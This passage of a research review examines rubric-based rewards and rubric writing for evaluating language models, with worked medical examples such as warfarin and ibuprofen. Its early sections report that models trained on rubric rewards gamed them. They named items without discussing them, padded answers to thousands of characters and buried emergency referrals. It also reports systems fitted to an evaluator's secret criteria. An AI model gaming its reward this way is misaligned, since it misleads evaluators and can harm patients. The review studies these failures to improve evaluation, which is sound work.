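The explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for it is correlational. They didn't train a second model on better-balanced rubrics to check whether the problem went away. They ran each setting only once and trained larger models only in experiments with a weak judge. The reversal was milder on HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced, with overall quality falling by 0.24 instead of 1.02. This fits the explanation, but it isn't a clean test because the model hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics.

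Only AI judges compared the answers. When scoring without a rubric, they were also told to score a response with many items and several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. Two of the five qualities they rated, conciseness and relevance, count against extra material. This standard may be sensible, but it isn't neutral, and a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Later experiments support the finding. Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with a different judge. When answers were judged without a rubric, the trained model's beat the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. However, this judging used the same instructions as before, so the result doesn't answer the objection to them.

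### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that points for minor content in a weighted sum can make up for missing essential content. The researchers tested this before any training by editing a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed.

| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
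| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than rewording did. So an answer with a dangerous omission can still score well under a reward for inclusion, as long as it includes enough of everything else.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on each conversation's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

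Length alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers halved the response limit, answers became 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1. Changing how the criteria were combined helped more. The researchers kept the wording but grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them, which brought the score to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score brought it to 36.7.

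This is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents it as a challenge. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, leaving more than two-thirds of the loss unexplained. The paper's full method also adds a "failure clause" to each group, such as a rule that delaying urgent care forfeits the credit. These clauses are absence-based criteria, so they partly correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. The model trained with the full method scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model.

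### What rubric rewards improve

The same paper reports benefits from ordinary rubric rewards. Across seven benchmarks, the average score rose from 39.2 to 45.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44.0 to 50.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Rubrics or AI judges determine most of those scores, so they may share the training reward's weaknesses. But scores also rose on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, from 41.1 to 44.7 for the smaller model and from 42.9 to 49.8 for the larger one. On MedQA, which has fixed answers to medical questions, the smaller model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 and the larger model's barely changed.

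The effect also depends on the task. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two AI judges almost always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model. In science, one judge chose the untrained model 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%, so a developer who used only one of them could conclude either that training had greatly improved the model's answers or that it had made them much worse.

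Even in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the judges without a rubric agreed that the trained model's answers were more complete. That improvement is useful to a developer whose model often leaves out necessary warnings, but the same training also added too much else.

### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric gives the model the same target throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 20% to 60% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between answers stayed fair. If a model has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, that habit no longer earns points every time.

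They trained models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, and used a stronger judge to track progress on other benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Criteria removed | Best score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
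| ResearchQA | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, stopping ordinary training at its peak score of 67.5 would have worked better than continuing with half the criteria removed. Stopping at the peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the cheap one. On the medical benchmark, removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

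Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results at every model size.

Their method mainly addresses a lenient training judge and habits that satisfy generic criteria. It can't correct a rubric's imbalance between presence-based and absence-based criteria, because it removes both at the same rate. The stronger judge also scored answers against rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone without a rubric would have found the answers better.

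Another approach is to write new criteria as the model changes. In OnlineRubrics, a language model compares the current model's answers with those of an earlier or separate model at each step, and adds criteria for differences that the original rubric missed. This could catch padding or invented facts that nobody anticipated. But Shan and Shao warn that a model and criteria that change together can form a feedback loop, and the criteria can drift from their original purpose.

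Ryu and colleagues compared this with several other remedies on medical prompts. Recall here is the weighted share of the rubric that answers covered, and precision is the share of sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both correct and necessary. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's when it was not given a rubric.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Average characters |
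|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Heavier weights on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria, for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric plus a precision term | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

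Heavier weights on absence-based criteria hardly helped, which suggests that the imbalance in weight isn't the whole problem. This is possibly because yes-or-no criteria don't measure how bad an answer is, so a response loses the same points for one unnecessary sentence as for fifty. The precision term does measure this, because every bad sentence lowers the score.

An AI judge matches each sentence to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion is worth one credit, split equally among the sentences matched to it, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence counts towards precision if it is correct and has enough credit. The reward is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

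The gain in the win rate is striking, though Ryu and colleagues proposed the winning method and built the versions of the other methods that they tested. A larger concern is that the method discourages padding but makes gaps in the rubric more harmful, because the rubric is now used to judge what is unnecessary as well as what is missing. Suppose the rubric for the limescale question lacks the warning about bleach. Under an ordinary rubric reward, adding the warning doesn't change a model's reward. With the precision term, it can lower the reward.

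### Getting hold of the list

A developer can fit a system to an evaluator's list without training on it. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system gains when its developer knows how an evaluation works, using 19 long-report requests from a TREC competition. Human assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests without help from a language model, and an AI judge checked which nuggets each report covered.

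The researchers' system, CRUCIBLE, imitates this evaluation. It writes its own list of nuggets, finds sentences in the source documents that address them, and assembles those sentences into a report. When the researchers gave it the assessors' secret nuggets to use in place of its own, its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When it also used the AI judge's secret prompts to discard sentences that the judge would reject, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including how well the citations supported the text.

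Readers might not have noticed the improvement. Members of the research team compared an ordinary CRUCIBLE report with one that used the secrets, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. The ordinary report had more figures on court cases and settlements, while the other was clearer about which company it meant and had citations that one member found more faithful. This informal comparison covered only two reports on one topic, so it can't show that the higher scores were meaningless. But if the near-perfect scores measured what readers want, the difference should have been obvious.

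Few developers would deliberately give a system the exact list. Dietz and colleagues are more worried about systems that guess it. CRUCIBLE's nuggets sometimes matched the assessors', including one about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a plaintiff. Overlap is likely to be greater when a language model also drafts the evaluator's list, as GPT-4o did for AutoNuggetizer. A system built on a similar model could then score well because both models tend to include the same optional facts.

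## How should a rubric be written so that it scores the response and not the rater?

Models learn to cover whatever a rubric lists, so a careless criterion can do more harm than a few unfair marks. For example, the criterion "Mentions side effects, interactions and alternatives" may be a poor fit for the question "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?", even though it sounds reasonable for any question about a medicine.

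### One poor criterion, rewritten

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Here are a short answer and a long one:

- "No, not unless your doctor or pharmacist agrees. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding."
- "Ibuprofen works well for most headaches. Its side effects include indigestion, nausea and dizziness. It interacts with several medicines, including some for high blood pressure. Alternatives include naproxen, paracetamol, rest and plenty of water."

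The long answer meets the criterion, although it ignores the warfarin and suggests naproxen, which carries the same danger. The short answer fails because it offers no alternative.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, advise rubric writers to split criteria that make several demands, so that a partly correct answer can earn partial credit. That wouldn't help here. The long answer would meet all three of the new criteria and the short one at most two. The criteria themselves have to change:

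| Criterion | Kind | Reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees | required | the question asks for it | +5 |
| Says that taking both raises the risk of bleeding | required | someone who has already taken both needs to know what to watch for | +4 |
| Names paracetamol as a possible alternative | welcome | the asker still has a headache | +2 |
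| Suggests aspirin, naproxen or a similar painkiller without the same warning | harmful | following the advice could cause bleeding | −5 |
| Gives general facts about ibuprofen that have no bearing on the question | irrelevant | the asker has to read past them | −1 |

The points follow the system in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria written by people. Criteria for what is essential or seriously harmful get weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, and the rest get smaller weights. The score is the same kind of weighted sum as a rubric reward, except that a partly met criterion counts half and only positive weights count toward the maximum.

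| Version | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Rewritten: required points | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Rewritten: welcome points | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Rewritten: deductions | 0 | −6 |
| Rewritten: score | 9/11 = 0.82 | −4/11 = −0.36 |

The new rubric doesn't favour answers just for being short. A longer answer that gave the warning, named paracetamol and included some unnecessary facts about ibuprofen would score 10/11, or 0.91. Whether it should beat the short answer is a matter of taste, so it makes sense to report required and welcome points separately, as the vital and okay labels allow.

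Sharma and colleagues expect a good explanation of a medical treatment to mention side effects or costs even if nobody asked. "Mentions side effects" is a fair criterion when the request is "explain this treatment", but the warfarin question is much narrower.

Experiments on HealthBench questions also favour writing criteria for each question. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that AI judges chose a good answer over a bad one more reliably with question-specific criteria than with general ones, which often produced ties. However, a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions, so judges could easily spot them with question-specific criteria.

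### A reason for every required point

The reasons in the table keep the rater's preferences out of the required points. A point is required only if the question asks for it, the asker needs it to act safely, or the answer would mislead without it. Nausea and dizziness meet none of these conditions, so the new list omits them. Another rater can still dispute the bleeding criterion, but can now address the stated reason for it.

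Requiring a reason for each criterion does little to keep out a rater's preferences if any reason is accepted. Rubricon, the rubric-writing program that Tkachenko and colleagues built, gives every criterion a rationale and a label. "Critical" criteria are necessary for a correct or safe answer, "major" ones are necessary for a complete answer, and "minor" ones only improve it. But people disagree about what a complete answer contains. The program's style guide also tells the model to "include everything you would want in a perfect response", which encourages it to list its own preferences.

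Rubricon is stricter about omissions that it finds later. It starts with five drafts from a language model and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's sample answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps in several ways. Completeness probing, the one aimed at omissions in good answers, works like this:

1. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric.
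2. A reviewer, also a language model, gets only the question and that answer. It names each missing point and explains why the gap matters. Its instructions rule out caveats about actions the asker didn't propose or situations the asker didn't describe, and allow it to find nothing missing.
3. Another model call discards points that the rubric already covers. It should turn a remaining point into a criterion only if an expert would consider any answer without it incomplete, whatever approach that answer took.
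4. Rubricon scores the sample answers against the new criterion. It deletes the criterion if the weak model passes it clearly more often than the strong one, or if an evasive answer could pass it.

Step 3 should rule out the resting time for chicken, since an answer can be correct without it. A less obvious case is the limescale criterion "Warns against mixing acid and bleach", which an answer that recommends a wet pumice stone doesn't need to meet because it involves no acid. A better criterion would deduct points from an answer that recommends an acid without telling the asker to flush the bleach away first.

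A criterion that begins "If the response recommends an acid" would mean the same thing, but AI judges can misapply such conditions. In one of Tkachenko and colleagues' examples, a criterion applied only if the response mentioned that lidocaine is officially an essential medicine, yet the judge gave a zero to a response that never mentioned this.

The same example shows that the filter can fail. The question was whether lidocaine is available in a Nigerian village. Completeness probing added a criterion that the response should advise against delaying necessary or emergency care to look for the drug. The asker hadn't described an emergency, but the criterion passed every later check.

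To test the whole program, Tkachenko and colleagues used its rubrics to rank eight new answers to each question, then compared the rankings with those from rubrics written by experts. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Rubric | Criteria per question | Correlation with experts' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| All five drafts merged | 103.2 | 0.402 |
| Rubricon after two rounds | 32.3 | 0.428 |

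Merging everything helped, but selectively adding and deleting criteria worked slightly better, with a third as many criteria. The best competing method reached 0.393. The evidence for completeness probing is weak, because it raised the correlation only from 0.388 to 0.395 in the first round. Searching for poor answers that the rubric would let through raised it more, from 0.362 to 0.388. There is no separate result for the condition in step 3.

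The experts' rubrics are also an imperfect standard. If experts habitually demand too much, a program that copies their demands will look better in this test.

### Who should write the list?

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently write criteria for each question without seeing any answers, so they couldn't base their expectations on a response. A senior reviewer then combined the lists and kept only the criteria that had consensus. Most rubrics ended up with four to six yes-or-no criteria.

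The researchers then asked AI judges to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs that people had already compared. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the people.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
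| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human-written rubrics added 22 to 28 percentage points for each of the seven judges tested. Some results are below the 50% that guessing would give because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pairs. Rubricon's rubrics didn't close the gap. They identified the preferred answer only 59.8% of the time, even though Tkachenko and colleagues counted only pairs with clearly different scores.

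A couple of well-chosen criteria can apparently work better than a long list. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two criteria picked at random from each human-written list, compared with 58.0% using a full rubric it wrote itself. Generating more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

A model-written rubric can penalise an answer for a supposed omission. In one example, the question was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a figure. People preferred the answer that asked for the rate. With the model's rubric, the judge rejected that answer for lacking a number and accepted the other.

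Human authors include unnecessary criteria too. Zhang and colleagues report that 10.1% of the human criteria they analysed got the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 17.9% of the model-written ones. On HealthBench, Dhole had a small AI model score physicians' answers against physicians' rubrics, and the answers averaged only 0.37. The physicians may have written hurriedly, or the model may have made mistakes, but the rubrics may also list more than a physician thinks worth telling a patient.

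Before using a rubric, its writers could collect several good answers that take different approaches and check whether each one meets every required point. If a good answer fails, either it has a real fault or the point shouldn't be required. This is safer than taking requirements from one expert answer. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model list the ways in which responses fell short of an expert's, but the resulting criteria tended to treat the expert's particular details and choices as requirements.

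A rubric written by several people can also be incomplete. If they must all agree on each criterion, they may delete a warning that only one of them knows to include, just as pooled votes can undervalue it. Sharma and colleagues instead had one person write the question and the criteria, a second review them until satisfied, and a third make final adjustments. This process makes it easier to keep unusual points, but the reviewers start from someone else's list and may not notice what it lacks. The question writers also chose topics they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in. The benchmark took over 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question, and few teams could spend that long on every question they use.

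### Yes-or-no questions

A team that has its list still has to decide how raters will apply it. CheckEval, a method that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, replaces ratings on a scale with yes-or-no questions. Jiang and colleagues report that this change raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45.

They also say that this figure is raw agreement, not corrected for luck. If so, part of the improvement could come from the change of scale alone, because two judges who answer at random agree 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 50% on a yes-or-no question. Raw agreement can hide a lot of disagreement. When Tkachenko and colleagues had non-experts re-mark 367 criteria from a professional benchmark, the non-experts matched the experts' verdicts 64.0% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck, was only 0.281.

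Even perfect agreement about whether an answer meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion was needed, as the resting time for chicken illustrates. Similarly, CheckEval succeeds in getting judges to agree, but its questions aren't necessarily the right ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it recovered 53.8% of the human-written criteria, the most of the five methods compared, but 68.7% of its own criteria matched no human-written criterion. The researchers call such criteria "hallucinations", which is too harsh, because the human lists were short and a point outside them can still be useful.

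Yes-or-no questions are also harder for AI judges than they look. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,486 cases in which a judge decides whether a response meets one criterion. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged equally over the "yes" and "no" cases, was 84.4% on the easier cases and 56.0% on the harder ones, little better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0% on the harder cases. Other AI models supplied the labels treated as correct, and people agreed with 85% of a sample, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

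Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist. This fits the earlier results on fact-by-fact checking, but judging each criterion separately is expensive. Rubricon's judge checks each criterion three times, so a rubric with 32 criteria requires 96 judgements for every response. Unnecessary criteria therefore waste money as well as distorting the score.

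Partial credit makes agreement harder. In ResearchRubrics, the AI judges matched people fairly well when the options were "met" and "not met", with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76. Adding "partly met" lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more useful. However, some of the drop is inevitable with three options instead of two. A strict yes-or-no rule also gives no credit to an answer that nearly meets a criterion.

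Short examples in the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03 on the yes-or-no scale. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and more examples lowered it by about 0.2. But if a criterion says "cites relevant research, such as" and names a paper, a judge may start to require that paper, a risk that this test doesn't measure.

### False statements, padding and length

A response that covers every required point can still be wrong about other things. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for completeness and correctness. They cite ExpertLongBench, a benchmark in which models covered over two-thirds of experts' checklist items on average, yet the best model's F1 for accuracy and coverage together was only 33.4%. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. With separate scores, a response can't make up for false claims by covering more points. However,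 someone must decide how much each score matters before the responses can be ranked.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, capping the total score when a response lacks a safety-critical point, so that welcome extras can't make up for a dangerous omission. A cap would make the labels matter even more, since one mistaken "safety-critical" label could fail an otherwise good answer.

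A criterion meant to catch false or irrelevant additions can be too easy to pass if it begins "Does not", because an answer that says nothing will pass it. If the warfarin rubric gave 5 points for "does not suggest naproxen", a blank page would earn them. Rubricon deletes many such criteria for this reason. In one example, a question about a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe, it deleted seven, six of them for being too easy to pass, and the correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925. The researchers chose this example for illustration, and it has only eight answers.

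The negative weights in ResearchRubrics avoid this problem. A criterion that reads "suggests naproxen" and carries −5 points penalises the dangerous answer without rewarding a blank page. But it covers only errors that its author foresaw, so the response's factual claims still need a separate check.

A fixed deduction for irrelevance also does little to control length. Longer reports still tended to score higher in ResearchRubrics, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI systems. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects useful information, but say they would need to vary length while keeping the content constant to be sure.

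A team could instead set a length limit for each task. It could write a plain answer with the required points and one or two welcome ones, then tell the models to use at most twice its length. The limit would be around 45 words for the warfarin question, while a research report might need thousands. TREC similarly allowed 100 characters per nugget. None of the studies described here tests a limit set separately for each question, and one that is too tight could make a model leave out a necessary warning.

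### A check that an evaluation team can run

A team that already has scores can find out how many of its deductions reflect the raters' own expectations. The procedure proposed below combines methods from this and earlier sections. None of the studies covered here has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose about 50 responses and delete something essential, such as a safety warning, from ten of them. Raters score all 50. Whenever they take marks off for an omission, they name the missing point and say what could happen to the asker without it.
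2. A second rater reads each question and response without seeing the first rater's list, and writes down anything missing. The team then shows this rater all the points raised about that response, in random order and without names or reasons, mixed with a few that nobody raised. The second rater marks each point as asked for, needed for safety, needed to avoid misleading the asker, or merely welcome.
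3. The team has the responses scored against one correct reference answer, then against another that differs only in its optional points. It also has them scored twice against the same reference, to see how much scores change by chance. An AI judge can do this quickly. With human raters, the team should leave a few weeks between rounds or use different people.
4. The team lists the scores that changed more after the swap than after simple repetition, and looks for the points responsible.

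The second rater starts without the first list because a persuasive reason can make almost any extra seem necessary. For each missing point, the results suggest what to do:

| Second rater's verdict | Does the score change with the reference? | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| needed | no | a real fault that raters notice anyway | keep the point as required |
| needed | yes | raters notice it only when the reference contains it | add it to the rubric |
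| merely welcome | no | the first rater's own expectation | stop deducting marks for it |
| merely welcome | yes | reference bias | remove it from the reference, or mark it as optional |

The ten damaged responses show whether the new rubric has made raters too lenient. If raters stop penalising responses for leaving out optional extras but also start overlooking the deleted warnings, the rubric hasn't improved the scoring. Two raters can also share a mistaken belief, as many people might about resting chicken, so the team should check factual points against a reliable source before making them required.

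### Needs that nobody listed

The strongest case against strict lists is that no author can foresee everything an asker may need. For example, a sudden, severe headache in someone who takes warfarin can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, so a careful answer might tell the asker to get urgent help if they have one. This advice earns no credit under the warfarin rubric, and a strict judge might even count it as irrelevant.

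Yes-or-no criteria are also a poor fit for some kinds of writing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their format sacrifices nuance to make its criteria easy to verify, and that this may not suit creative work. Sometimes two answers meet every criterion, so the list can't show which is better. In one such case in RubricBench, the judge chose between two answers about drinking water by using a consideration that wasn't on the list.

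It therefore makes sense to use a holistic rating alongside the rubric, as many clinical exams do with global ratings. Without holistic ratings, Mahmoud and colleagues would have seen only that training raised their medical model's rubric scores.

Averaging a holistic rating into the score would also bring back the preferences that the rubric is meant to keep out, including a liking for long answers. The rating is more useful for deciding which responses to review. When it disagrees sharply with the rubric, someone can read the response, write down what the rubric missed, and ask a second rater whether the asker needed it. If the second rater agreed that the warning about sudden headaches was necessary, the team would add it as a required point worth 5, and the short answer's score would fall from 0.82 to 9/16, or 0.56.
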